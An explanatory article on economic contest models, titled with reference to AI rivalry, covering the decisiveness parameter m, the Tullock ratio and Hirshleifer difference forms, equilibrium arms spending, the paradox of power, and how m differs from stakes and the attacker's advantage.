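# Decisiveness in contest models of AI rivalry: how small leads become large differences in winning

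## What is a contest model, and what does its decisiveness parameter measure?

In economics, a contest is a situation in which rivals spend resources they cannot get back for a chance at a prize. Economists model patent races, lawsuits and arms races as the same kind of game, using a formula called the contest success function to turn the rivals' efforts into each side's chance of winning. Most versions of the formula contain a decisiveness parameter, written m, which sets how strongly a lead in effort raises that chance. A state that outspends its rival by a tenth gains little advantage when m is low, but almost always wins when m is high enough. Much of the disagreement over whether a small lead in advanced AI would let one state dominate another is about how large m is.

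In a simple contest model, two states want the same prize, such as a disputed province or control of a technology, which is worth V to each of them. State 1 puts effort x1 into arms, state 2 puts in x2, and each unit of effort uses up one unit of value. If p1 is state 1's chance of winning, its expected payoff is p1·V − x1, with x1 subtracted whether it wins or loses. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* use much the same set-up for two nations disputing an outside resource, and assume that both are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average payoff. The model applies even if the states never fight. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, treat arming as raising a state's chance of winning if conflict comes, and as a deterrent and a bargaining tool in the meantime.

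Each state's best effort depends on what it expects the other to do. The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of efforts in which each is the best reply to the other. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each state's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. If both spend 25, each wins half the time and nets 25 on average. A state that cut its effort to 20 would win 44.4% of the time and net 24.4. If it raised its effort to 30, it would win 54.5% of the time and net 24.5. Neither state gains by changing its effort, so 25 each is an equilibrium.

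### The ratio form

In that example the two states burn half the prize between them, and the American economist Gordon Tullock was after exactly this sort of figure. Tullock was writing about rent seeking, the money that firms and lobbies spend to win political favours. Most writers assumed that the bidders spend the full value of the favour. In an essay of 1980, reprinted as Tullock (2001), *Efficient Rent Seeking*, he objected that this need not be true, because average and marginal cost can differ. To work out what bidders would spend he needed a rule for who wins. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, set out the game: two players bid, and the higher bidder does not always win, since the politician may have other considerations or may judge the bids badly. Tullock's rule was

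p1 = x1^m / (x1^m + x2^m)

This formula is called the ratio form, and it is older than the essay. In *Contest functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) point to an advertising game from 1958 that used it.

Dividing p1 by p2 gives a simpler form, p1/p2 = (x1/x2)^m. The odds of winning are the ratio of the efforts, raised to the power m. A 1% lead therefore improves the odds by 1% at m = 1 and by about 5% at m = 5. A 10% lead makes the effort ratio 1.1, so the odds are 1.1 to 1 at m = 1 (a win probability of 0.52), 1.61 to 1 at m = 5 (0.62), and 6.73 to 1 at m = 20 (0.87).

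| m | 10% lead | 50% lead | Double the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.87 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

When m = 0, effort has no effect and the contest is a coin toss. In the limit as m goes to infinity, any lead guarantees a win. Economists call this limit the all-pay auction, because the highest bidder takes the prize and the losers pay their bids too. According to Baye and colleagues, Tullock suggested letting the exponent go to infinity as one way to avoid the problems that large values cause for the equilibrium. The same limit appears in military theory. In the combat equations that Lanchester published in 1916, the force that is larger after adjusting for fighting quality is certain to win. For any finite m, a small enough lead barely raises the probability of winning above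 one half. Even at m = 20, a 1% lead gives a probability of only 0.55.

One reason the stronger side can lose is luck. Suppose that each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. With the right distribution for the random factor, the probabilities of winning take exactly the ratio form. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that m is then an inverse measure of noise, so the higher m is, the less luck matters.

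Another answer, which suits research better than battle, builds on an equivalence between contests and research tournaments that Jia and colleagues credit to Fu and Lu. In this account, effort produces independent attempts at a problem, and the side with the best attempt wins. If one side makes 11 attempts and the other makes 10, the first side has the best attempt with probability 11/21, or about 0.52. This is the ratio form at m = 1. For a higher m, attempts have to grow faster than effort, so that at m = 2, 10% more effort produces 21% more attempts. A high m can therefore mean that luck plays little part in the contest, or that effort has increasing returns. The formula is the same in both cases, so someone who sees only who won could not tell them apart.

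In both cases, the stakes, meaning how much better it is to win than to lose, enter the payoff through V, not m. Modellers represent an attacker's edge over a defender with another number, which multiplies one side's effort.

### Hirshleifer's alternative

The economist Jack Hirshleifer took Tullock's formula out of lobbying and applied it to conflict in general, from wars and strikes to lawsuits and sibling rivalry. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, called m the "mass effect parameter" and then argued that the ratio form was only one of two natural families. In the other, chances depend on the difference between the efforts:

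p1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(x1 − x2)))

This is the logistic difference form, and it has the same two limits. At m = 0 the contest is a coin toss. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, proved that as the noise vanishes, the two sides' equilibrium payoffs approach those of the all-pay auction. The two forms differ between these limits, most visibly for a side with no arms.

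In the ratio form, a side with zero effort is certain to lose to a rival with any arms, while in the difference form it still has some chance of winning. With m = 0.04, an unarmed state has a probability of winning of about 0.02 against a rival with 100 units of arms, and 0.31 against a rival with 20. Hirshleifer thought this more realistic, because finding and extracting the spoils takes resources even when nobody resists, so a state that surrenders need not expect to lose everything.

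In the ratio form, if neither state has any arms, the first to buy a single rifle raises its chance of winning from a half to one, so two unarmed states can never be an equilibrium. Nor can one state give up while the other stays armed, because the armed state would want to cut its spending to almost nothing, and the other would then gain by resisting. Hirshleifer called this a crucial flaw in the ratio form, since peace and submission do happen.

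The difference form allows outcomes in which neither side arms or only one does. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, m is 0.04 and the prize is worth 100 to each side. Neither arms, because the first unit of effort would bring in no more than it costs, and each side nets 50. In another, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more spends about 66, while the other spends nothing and keeps a 7% chance of winning. The objection to the ratio form is weaker than it seems, though, because Hirshleifer's "peace" is complete disarmament, and most states at peace with their rivals have armies. The ratio form, in which both sides always arm, could still be a good model of deterrence even though it is a poor model of disarmament.

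Hirshleifer's second complaint was that the ratio form misplaces the point where extra effort helps most. Military experience suggested to him that a force gains most when it goes from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. A graph of p1 against x1 would then be steepest at equal forces, as the logistic curve is. In the ratio form with m above 1, the steepest point comes earlier. At m = 3, for example, it comes when a side has 79% of its rival's effort and a one-in-three chance of winning. For m of 1 or less, returns diminish from the first unit of effort, so the curve never gets steeper.

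He compared this with Dupuy's curves for combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, which generally put the steepest point slightly off equality. Dupuy attributed this to German units being more effective man for man. The complaint hardly matters when m is high. At m = 20, the steepest point of the ratio form is at 99.5% of the rival's effort.

### Which form, and in what units?

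The difference form has a drawback of its own: m depends on the units of effort. If two states spend 110 and 100 billion dollars on arms and m is 0.2 in the difference form, the leader wins with probability 0.88, about what the ratio form gives at m = 20. If spending is instead measured in millions, the gap is 10,000 rather than 10, and m must be 0.0002 to give the same probability. A value of m in the difference form is therefore meaningless without the unit, whereas m in the ratio form is a pure number.

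The choice of form also affects the predictions. If both states double their budgets, to 220 and 200 billion, the leader's chance of winning stays at 0.87 in the ratio form. In the difference form it rises to 0.98, because the gap has doubled. The two forms can agree closely for rivals of similar size at a given moment, but they give different results when one side is far behind or when both are growing fast.

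*Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives each of the two forms from a short list of requirements, which *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) states in terms of armies, where effort means arms. The sides' chances of winning add up to one, more arms improve a side's chance, and two sides that swap arms also swap chances. The key requirement, independence from irrelevant alternatives, is that the outcome of a battle between two parties depends on their own arms and not on those of any third party. Together, these requirements imply that each side has a weight that rises with its effort, and that its chance of winning is its weight divided by the sum of all the sides' weights.

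One more requirement determines the shape of the weight. The model takes the ratio form if multiplying everyone's arms by the same factor leaves all chances unchanged, and the logistic difference form if adding the same amount to everyone's arms does. A modeller therefore has to decide whether 11 divisions against 10 gives the same chances as 110 against 100 or as 101 against 100.

The ratio form therefore looks like the better default. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2015), in *An Axiomatization of Difference-Form Contest Success Functions*, accept that indifference to units is desirable when effort means money or battalions, but they deny that difference forms must lack it. If chances depend on the difference between the logarithms of the efforts, a change of units cancels out. This is right, but the logistic formula with log efforts is the ratio form again, so it isn't a separate option. Ewerhart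 also showed that if a smooth rule treats the sides alike and doesn't depend on units, its steepest point can't be exactly at equal forces. Anyone who wants that property, Hirshleifer's second, has to give up smoothness, equal treatment of the sides or indifference to units.

Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, notes that the axiomatic proofs need at least three contestants and that Blavatskyy had found counterexamples with two. With only two contestants, there is no third party for the independence requirement to exclude. For example, applying the cumulative normal function to the logarithm of the effort ratio gives a rule that is symmetric, rises with effort and doesn't depend on units, but isn't the ratio form. The axioms therefore support the ratio form for a two-state rivalry only if the same rule would still hold with a third state in the contest.

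Yu also derives a compromise in which each side has a headstart, a fixed weight that it holds before making any effort. A side that makes no effort then keeps some chance of winning, even in a ratio-type formula. However, the chances again depend on the scale of the efforts. In Yu's example, three sides make efforts of 2, 1 and 0 and each has a headstart of 1, so the leader's chance of winning is 1/2. If all three double their efforts, the leader's chance rises to 5/9.

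None of this proves that one form is correct. In *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, Ewerhart and Sun explain that luck multiplies effort in the ratio form and adds to it in the difference form. They say either may be plausible, depending on the application. Hirshleifer's own rule of thumb was that the ratio form fits an open battlefield with full information and weapons that stay effective, while the difference form fits where there are refuges, poor information and tired victors. In practice, economists mostly use the ratio form for a more practical reason. Jia and Skaperdas explain that with the logistic form, many models have no equilibrium in which each side settles on a single level of effort, so the sides have to randomise.

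Hirshleifer later called m the "decisiveness parameter", the name now common in this literature. In the abstract of *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer, 2000), he wrote that it "scales the degree to which force preponderance translates into differential success". He also claimed that in the long run one power is likely to end up dominant unless decisiveness is relatively low, because success leads to further success. This claim is about repeated contests, in which the winner of one round brings more resources to the next. In a single round, m sets only the odds of winning.

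### A chance of everything, or a share?

So far p1 has been a probability. Hirshleifer allowed a second reading from the start, in which p1 is the share of the prize that state 1 gets for certain. Under the first reading, p1 = 0.62 with a prize of 100 means that state 1 has a 62% chance of taking all 100 and a 38% chance of getting nothing. Under the second, state 1 gets 62 and state 2 gets 38.

A risk-neutral state values a 62% chance of winning 100 the same as a certain share of 62, because both are worth 62 on average. Its best replies and the equilibrium are the same under either reading, which is why many models leave the choice between them unspecified. A risk-averse state prefers the certain share. If the value it puts on an outcome is proportional to the square root of what it gets, a 62% chance of 100 is worth only as much to it as a certain 38, so it would give up a large part of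 its expected gain to divide the prize instead of gambling for it.

The two readings also imply different outcomes, whatever the states' attitudes to risk. If the model gives each state's share, a high m means a lopsided split in which the weaker state still holds something it can use in the next round. If the model gives each state's probability of winning, a high m means that the stronger state will probably win and the loser will be left with nothing.

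## How does decisiveness change what rivals spend on arms?

Two equal rivals who compete for a fixed prize spend more on arms as m rises, until at m = 2 they spend as much as the prize is worth. To see why, consider what one more unit of arms brings in. In the ratio form it raises state 1's chance of winning by about m·p1·p2/x1, so the gain is V times that amount, and the cost is one. State 1 does best where gain and cost are equal. Economists call this the first-order condition, and here it gives

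x1 = m·p1·p2·V

State 2's condition is the same, with x2 on the left. If the prize is worth V to both, the right-hand sides are identical, so the efforts are equal, each side wins half the time, and each spends mV/4. For a prize of 100 the results are:

| m | Each spends | Together | Each nets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0 |

The extra arms don't change either state's chance of winning, which is one half whatever m is. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that each state would gain mV/4 if they agreed to disarm and split the prize, but under anarchy there is no higher authority to enforce the agreement. They also find that, for m up to 1, a bigger prize leads both states to arm more but still leaves them better off, because each state's half of the prize grows by more than its spending on arms.

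### Above m = 2

At m = 3 the formula gives an effort of 75 each. The two states would then spend a total of 150 on a prize of 100 and lose 25 each on average, so either would do better to spend nothing. But the ratio form also rules out an equilibrium in which one side spends nothing, so no pair of fixed efforts is an equilibrium.

Baye and colleagues showed that each state instead randomises over several levels of effort, with probabilities such that the other state cannot gain by changing its own effort. In one of their examples, m is 3, the prize is worth 3 units, and the states can bid only whole units. Each bids 0 with probability 1/7, 1 with probability 3/7 and 2 with probability 3/7. Together they spend about 86% of the prize's value on average.

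That average can never exceed the prize, at any m, because a player can always avoid a loss by bidding nothing. Baye and colleagues proved that in a symmetric equilibrium with m above 2, the players together spend on average at least 1 − 2/Q of the prize, where Q is the prize's value divided by the smallest unit they can bid. For a prize worth 80 units, that is at least 97.5%. If players can bid any amount, they spend the prize's full value on average. Average spending by equal rivals therefore rises in a straight line until m = 2 and stays flat above it, so if two evenly matched states spend the full value of the prize, their spending is consistent with any m of 2 or more.

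Spending becomes less predictable when m is above 2. In the all-pay auction, where m is infinite, each side picks an effort between 0 and V, with every level equally likely. Baye, de Vries and Kovenock (1999) calculated in *The incidence of overdissipation* that two players then together spend more than the prize is worth half the time, though never on average. For m between 2 and infinity, Ewerhart (2014) found in *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests* that players use only certain levels of effort. There are infinitely many of these levels, increasingly close together towards zero, and a player who chooses a level in between does worse, which he calls a cost of being "halfhearted".

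The model requires only that neither side can predict the other's effort, so it can apply even though defence ministries don't set their budgets at random. That assumption is fair for secret programmes but poor for published budgets.

### Fighting over what both sides produce

A model with a fixed prize leaves out what soldiers and steel could have produced instead. In Hirshleifer's model of production and fighting, the rivals fight over their own output. Garfinkel and Skaperdas credit Trygve Haavelmo with the first such model, in 1954, but hardly anyone followed it up until Hirshleifer built his own in the 1980s.

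State 1 has resources R1 and state 2 has R2. Each puts some of its resources into arms and the rest into production, and everything the two produce goes into one pool. The contest success function then determines who gets the pool, or how they divide it. State 1's expected income is

p1·(R1 + R2 − x1 − x2)

One more unit of arms still raises p1 by m·p1·p2/x1, and state 1's expected gain is now that increase times the pool. The extra unit also shrinks the pool by one unit, but state 1 bears that loss only if it wins, so its expected loss is p1 instead of 1. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected loss gives x1 = m·p2·(pool), and the same steps for state 2 give x2 = m·p1·(pool).

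Both conditions can hold only if the two states put equal effort into arms. If state 1 had more arms than state 2, its condition would require p2 to be larger than p1, so the better-armed state would have the worse chance of winning, which is impossible. Each state therefore wins half the time. When both have resources R, each puts the fraction m/(1+m) into arms and ends up with R/(1+m). The share going to arms is a third at m = 0.5, a half at m = 1, and four fifths at m = 4.

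This model has a definite equilibrium at every m, with no threshold at m = 2. The fixed-prize contest didn't have one at every m, because a state could drop out and keep its money. Here a state that drops out loses everything it produces, so it always does better with some arms. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, concludes that a higher m always means more guns and less butter in this model. As an illustration, he suggests that the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War had a higher m than the feudal levies of medieval Europe, though he doesn't estimate m for either.

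### The paradox of power

The argument that the efforts must be equal does not depend on the size of R1 or R2. A rich state and a poor one therefore buy the same quantity of arms and split the pool evenly. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) named this result and explained that the poorer side has more to gain from fighting over the pool than from adding its own small output to it, so it puts a larger share of its resources into arms.

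Suppose one state has resources of 120 and the other has 60. When decisiveness (m) is 1, each spends 45 on arms, which is 37.5% of the richer state's resources and 75% of the poorer state's. The remaining 90 forms the pool they compete for, and each gets 45, even though the richer state began with twice as much.

There is a limit, because the poorer state can't spend more than it has. Each side wants to spend m/(1+m) times the average of R1 and R2. The poorer side can afford this only if the richer has no more than (2+m)/m times its resources, a ratio of 3 at m = 1, 2 at m = 2 and 1.5 at m = 4. Past that limit the poorer state puts everything into arms and produces nothing, while the richer one outspends it. For resources of 120 and 60, solving the conditions gives:

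| m | Richer side's arms | Poorer side's arms | Pool | Richer side's income | Poorer side's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| 10 | 72 | 60 | 48 | 41 | 7 |

At m = 4 the richer state does better than its rival, but by less than the two-to-one advantage it started with. Hirshleifer called this the weak form of the paradox. Fighting widens the original gap only when m is above about 4.3, which fits his statement that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only when decisiveness is high enough. Skaperdas's "always" also needs a qualification here. Once the poorer side has nothing left to add, the richer side can win with a smaller margin as m rises, so its arms peak at about 72 near m = 7 and fall to 65 by m = 50.

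Even where the paradox holds, it depends on the model's other assumptions. If the states differ in productivity instead of resources, the less productive one arms more, since it gives up less output for each gun. A state half as productive as its rival wins 59% of the time at m = 1 and 64% at m = 4. Skaperdas connects this with the steppe peoples who conquered richer settled states from Rome to China, and with the medieval Arab historian Ibn Khaldun, who built a theory of history on such conquests. But he warns against taking the result literally, because extra resources do generally bring extra power when states are risk-averse or produce different goods that are worth more together. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith tested the prediction in the laboratory in *The Paradox of Power*.

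### When the weaker side gives up

In a contest for a fixed prize, a weaker side behaves quite differently. Suppose that the prize is worth 100 to one state and 10 to the other. The first-order conditions become x1 = m·p1·p2·100 and x2 = m·p1·p2·10. The first state always spends ten times as much as the second, so its odds of winning are 10^m to 1, and total spending is

110·m·p1·p2

A rise in m affects this in two ways. It makes each unit of arms more effective, which raises spending in proportion to m. It also makes the contest more lopsided, which lowers p1·p2, since that product is largest when both chances are one half. The first effect adds to total spending at the rate 1/m, and the second subtracts from it at the rate (p1 − p2)·ln 10. They cancel when

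m·ln 10·(p1 − p2) = 1

At m = 0.67 the odds are 4.7 to 1, so the chances are 0.82 and 0.18, and the left-hand side is 0.67 × 2.30 × 0.65, or 1.0. Total spending peaks there and then falls by about half:

| m | Stronger side spends | Weaker side spends | Total | Weaker side's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 0.36 |
| 0.67 | 9.7 | 1.0 | 10.7 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 9.1 | 0.09 |
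| 1.5 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 5.8 | 0.05 |
| 2 or more | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.05 |

Above m = 1.08 the spending figures are averages, because the weaker state randomises between arming and staying out. It stays out 84% of the time at m = 1.5 and 90% of the time at m = 2. The stronger state then spends less too, because it rarely faces an armed rival. At m = 2, two equal rivals competing for a prize of 100 would spend all 100 between them, about eighteen times as much as this pair.

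Sahm (2022), in *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players*, proved that total effort rises and then falls as m increases whenever the two valuations differ. He studied organisers who can choose m, for instance by changing the rules of a sport or the size of a jury. The more unequal the players are, the lower the m at which effort peaks, and Wang (2010), in *The Optimal Accuracy Level in Asymmetric Contests*, found the same for players who differ in ability. The fall after the peak is small when the players are nearly matched. If the prize is worth twice as much to one side as to the other, spending peaks near m = 1.38 and is only about 10% lower at m = 2 and beyond.

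So a higher m makes a poor state spend everything it has on arms in Hirshleifer's production model, but makes a weak state give up in the fixed-prize contest. The predictions differ because the models make different assumptions about what a state keeps if it doesn't fight. In the fixed-prize contest, a state keeps any money it doesn't spend, so one with little chance of winning can stay out. In the production model, whatever a state doesn't spend on arms goes into a pool that the other side can take. It is therefore plausible that a weak state would give up in a dispute over a distant province, but much less plausible when its own territory is at stake.

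### When a balance of arms can last

Both models let the rivals arm once, with resources that nobody can take from them beforehand. But states that fight over land or oilfields buy later arms with the resources they hold now. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer 1995) studies whether a balance between such rivals can last. It defines anarchy as a system in which participants seize and defend resources without regulation from above. The book version (Hirshleifer 2009) gives examples ranging from international struggles over resources to gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago and male elephant seals fighting over females.

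Anarchy in this sense is a kind of order, since each rival holds something and defends it. Hirshleifer concluded that it lasts only if decisiveness is low enough for fighting to have strongly diminishing returns and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive.

A simple case shows why the first condition matters. Suppose two states spend the same share of their resources on arms in every round, and the contest then divides all resources between them in proportion to their arms spending raised to the power m. The ratio of their holdings after each round is the previous ratio raised to the power m. At m = 0.5, a 10% lead shrinks to 5% after one round and 2% after two. At m = 2, it grows to 21%, then 46%, then 114%, and after the fourth round the leader holds 4.6 times as much as its rival. The threshold between shrinking and growing leads is m = 1, which is also where Hausken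 (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, places the breakdown in Hirshleifer's model. This is much lower than the threshold of m = 2 at which a single contest between equals no longer has an equilibrium in definite efforts.

The income condition can fail at an even lower m. In the one-round production model, two states with resources of 100 each are both left with an income of 100/(1+m). If a state needs 60 to survive, neither survives once m is above 0.67, even though their forces are balanced.

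According to Hirshleifer, a breakdown can lead to hierarchy, in which some participants come to control the rest. It can also lead to what he called amorphy, in which nobody holds or defends anything and everyone consumes what they find, as fish do in the open sea.

Hausken disputes the threshold. Hirshleifer treated each side as a single decision-maker, but Hausken models each side as a group whose members may leave the fighting to others. Fighting and production can then coexist when m is above 1, although a high m makes the balance easier to upset. The objection seems stronger for tribes and gangs than for modern states, which use taxes and conscription to make their members contribute.

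### Four outcomes in the difference form

The results so far use the ratio form, in which a rivalry without arms is impossible. In the logistic difference form, one more unit of arms raises the chance of winning by m·p1·p2, which is at most m/4. A state that values the prize at 4/m or less therefore has no reason to arm, whatever its rival does. At m = 0.04 the threshold is 100, which is why neither side armed in Hirshleifer's example of peace.

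Hirshleifer worked out the cases in which both sides choose definite efforts but left the other cases open. Ewerhart settled them by proving that the contest always has exactly one equilibrium, which falls into one of four types depending on how much the prize is worth to each side.

In *peace*, neither side values the prize above 4/m, and neither arms. In *submission*, one side values it above 4/m and arms, while the other spends nothing. This happens if the weaker side's valuation is below the threshold, or if the stronger side's is so much higher that its arms make resistance pointless. *Insurgency* occurs when the stronger side values the prize far more than its rival but not by enough to subdue it. The stronger side keeps a constant force, and the weaker side usually does nothing but occasionally attacks with a larger one. In *war*, both sides are above the threshold and their valuations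 are closer together, and both vary their efforts unpredictably. For m = 0.04, the conditions give these examples:

| Prize is worth | Outcome | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | Peace | Nothing |
| 400 and 100 | Submission | 66 and 0 |
| 3,000 and 200 | Insurgency | 125 by the stronger side; by the weaker, 169 about 1.5% of the time and otherwise 0 |
| 200 and 200 | War | Both sides randomise |

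A rival above the threshold is hard to force into outright submission. A state would have to value the prize at about 3,800 to subdue a rival that values it at 200. The names of the types refer only to patterns of effort, not to whether an armed state would decide to attack.

In the difference form, raising m has the same effect as raising both valuations in proportion, so it can turn peace into war. When each side values the prize at 100, this happens once m exceeds 0.04. A higher m can also lead a side that had given up to arm. If m doubles to 0.08 for the pair with valuations of 400 and 100, the stronger state would spend 42.5 against an unarmed rival. The weaker state could respond by spending 64.5, which would give it an 85% chance of winning and a net payoff of about 21, compared with 3 if it did nothing. Submission is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and the outcome is war. In the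 ratio form, a higher m discourages the weaker side, so the prediction for unequal rivals depends on which form is right.

Ewerhart concludes that better weapons more often start conflicts than end them. When arms become cheaper for the weaker side, submission can turn into insurgency and then into war. He suggests that the fur trade had a similar effect by making firearms affordable for Native Americans. A large advance by one side alone can instead turn war into submission, and his example is the atomic bomb in 1945. He offers these cases as illustrations and doesn't test the model on them.

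The equilibria don't require very sophisticated states. Ewerhart showed that if each side chooses its best reply to the other's record of past efforts, the frequency of each effort level converges to its equilibrium value. The typology is more sensitive to how luck is distributed. It holds for logistic and normal distributions, but under a uniform distribution insurgency disappears, except when the weaker side's valuation is exactly at the threshold.

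## Does decisiveness measure the size of the prize, the attacker's advantage, or something else?

Someone who calls a rivalry "winner-take-all" may mean that the winner gets nearly everything, that a slight lead is enough to win, or that whoever attacks first wins. Contest models use a separate number for each, and decisiveness concerns only the effect of a slight lead.

If winning is worth W to a state and losing is worth L, the prize gap, G = W − L, is how much better winning is than losing. A state that spends a on arms and wins with probability p expects pW + (1 − p)L − a, which equals L + pG − a. The first term, L, doesn't depend on arms, so it doesn't affect how much the state should spend. A state that gains 100 by winning and nothing by losing should arm as much as one that gains 20 by winning and loses 80 otherwise, even though the second state is much worse off.

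Rivals in the same contest can have different prize gaps. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes the British foreign secretary Sir Edward Grey on the naval race with Germany before the First World War. Grey told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. His claim is about the stakes, and it would hold whether naval superiority required a lead of 5% or 50%. Jervis thought Grey was only half right, because the British navy could seize German colonies and trade.

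The attacker's multiplier, λ, measures how much attacking helps. If the attacker has arms a and the defender has arms b, the attacker wins with probability

p = λa^m / (λa^m + b^m)

or, in odds, p/(1 − p) = λ(a/b)^m. When m is 1, λ = 3 means that one unit of attacking force is worth three units of defending force. At any m, λ is the attacker's odds when the forces are equal. But the exchange rate between the forces is λ^(1/m), so with λ = 3 and m = 2, one attacking unit is worth only 1.73 defending units.

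### What each number does to spending

Suppose the prize gap is G for both states and they know in advance who will attack. The multiplier changes p, but the first-order conditions keep the form they have in a contest without an attacker:

a = m·p·(1 − p)·G and b = m·p·(1 − p)·G

So the attacker and the defender spend the same amount, however large λ is. With equal forces the attacker's odds are simply λ, so p = λ/(1 + λ), and each side's effort is

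a = b = mλG / (1 + λ)^2

This is an equilibrium only if neither state would do better by spending nothing. As m rises, the state more likely to lose is the first to gain from dropping out. When λ is above 1, that state is the defender, which wins with probability 1/(1 + λ) and breaks even at m = 1 + 1/λ. The formula therefore holds for m up to 1 + 1/λ, or up to 1 + λ if λ is below 1. The limit is 2 when attacking confers no advantage (λ = 1), as in the symmetric contest, and 1.33 when λ = 3. Above the limit, at least one side has to randomise its spending.

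Starting from a baseline in which all three numbers are 1, and changing one at a time, the formula gives:

| Case | Each spends | Attacker's chance | Attacker nets | Defender nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = G = λ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| G = 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| m = 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| λ = 3 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

Doubling the prize gap G and doubling decisiveness m have the same effect on arms spending. Equal rivals with λ = 1 each spend mG/4, so an outsider who saw both defence budgets could not tell whether m or G had gone up. But doubling the prize gap doubles what each state nets, while doubling decisiveness reduces it to zero.

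Raising λ to 3 lowers spending by a quarter, and so does lowering it to 1/3. At λ = 9 each side spends 0.09. The more lopsided the contest is, the less likely it is that one more unit of arms will change who wins. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, derive the same spending for the case m = 1. They explain that a slightly larger army matters less when the outcome depends mostly on who attacks. They get the same figure when both states attack at once and luck decides which of them ends up on the defensive. These results apply to spending on a war that both sides expect. They don't show that offensive weapons lead to small armies in general, because in the same model the arms needed to deter an attack in peacetime increase with λ.

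### How to tell them apart

Budgets can't separate m from G, but the odds of winning with unequal forces can, because the prize gap does not appear in the formula for those odds. A side with 50% more arms and no attacker's advantage wins 60% of the time at m = 1 and 69% of the time at m = 2, whatever the prize is worth.

The same method separates m from λ. Suppose attackers win 75% of battles between equal forces. Their odds are 3 to 1, so λ is 3. Now suppose the attacker has twice the defender's force. If attackers win 86% of these battles, their odds have doubled to 6 to 1, so m is 1. If they win 92%, their odds have quadrupled to 12 to 1, so m is 2. On a graph of the logarithm of the odds against the logarithm of the force ratio, m is the slope of the line and λ sets its height where the forces are equal.

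The model predicts that rivals with the same stakes and costs will arm equally, which would leave no unequal battles to study. The data therefore have to come from rivals that differ in some way. For instance, a state that pays half as much per unit of arms as its rival would buy twice as many, and its odds of winning would then be 2^m to 1 with λ = 1.

Another approach is to estimate the prize gap G directly and infer m from the fraction of G that each rival spends, which is m/4 for equal rivals. This might work for an oilfield with a known income. It is much less promising if the prize is national survival, or control of a technology whose value nobody knows. It also fails above m = 2, where average spending no longer depends on m. Doubling G still doubles average spending in that range, so a change in average spending there would indicate a change in G rather than in m.

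### Why a high m looks like an attacker's advantage

With equal forces and λ = 1, the attacker wins half the time at every value of m. A state gains nothing by attacking first instead of being attacked, so the first-strike advantage is zero even if m is 20.

That changes if the first strike destroys some of the rival's forces before they can be used. Suppose both sides start with 100 units and the striker destroys 10 of the rival's. The striker now has 100 against 90, so its odds of winning are (100/90)^m. Its chance of winning is 0.53 at m = 1 and 0.74 at m = 10. The first-strike advantage, which is the difference between a side's chance of winning if it strikes first and if it is struck first, rises from 0.05 to 0.48. A strike that destroys a fraction d of the rival's forces has the same effect on the odds as an attacker's multiplier of 1/(1 − d)^m. An observer who knows only that the side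 that strikes first tends to win could easily attribute this to offensive technology, even when the strike does little damage and the advantage is large mainly because m is high.

But a high m magnifies any difference in force, including one that favours the defender. If the attacker loses 10% of its force crossing open ground or a minefield, before the main fight begins, the numbers are reversed:

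| m | No early losses | Defender loses 10% first | Attacker loses 10% first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

*(attacker's chance of winning)*

So a high m can make attacking very attractive or close to suicidal, depending on what happens to the forces at the start, which m does not measure.

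### What "offense dominance" has meant

International relations scholars discuss these questions under the name "offense-defense balance". Jervis did much to popularize the term, which he used to explain when the security dilemma is severe. The security dilemma is the problem that the steps one state takes to make itself safer often make other states less safe. In his 1995 conference paper *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, the political scientist James Fearon noted that many scholars since Jervis had made the balance one of their chief explanations of war, so the definition of the balance matters to those explanations.

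Jervis gave the offence-defence balance two meanings, neither of which corresponds to m. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar that its rival spends on forces for attack. This corresponds to λ, or at least to λ adjusted for what each kind of force costs. The second is whether it is better to attack or to defend with the forces that a state already has. This corresponds to the first-strike advantage, which can come from λ or from a damaging first strike magnified by m.

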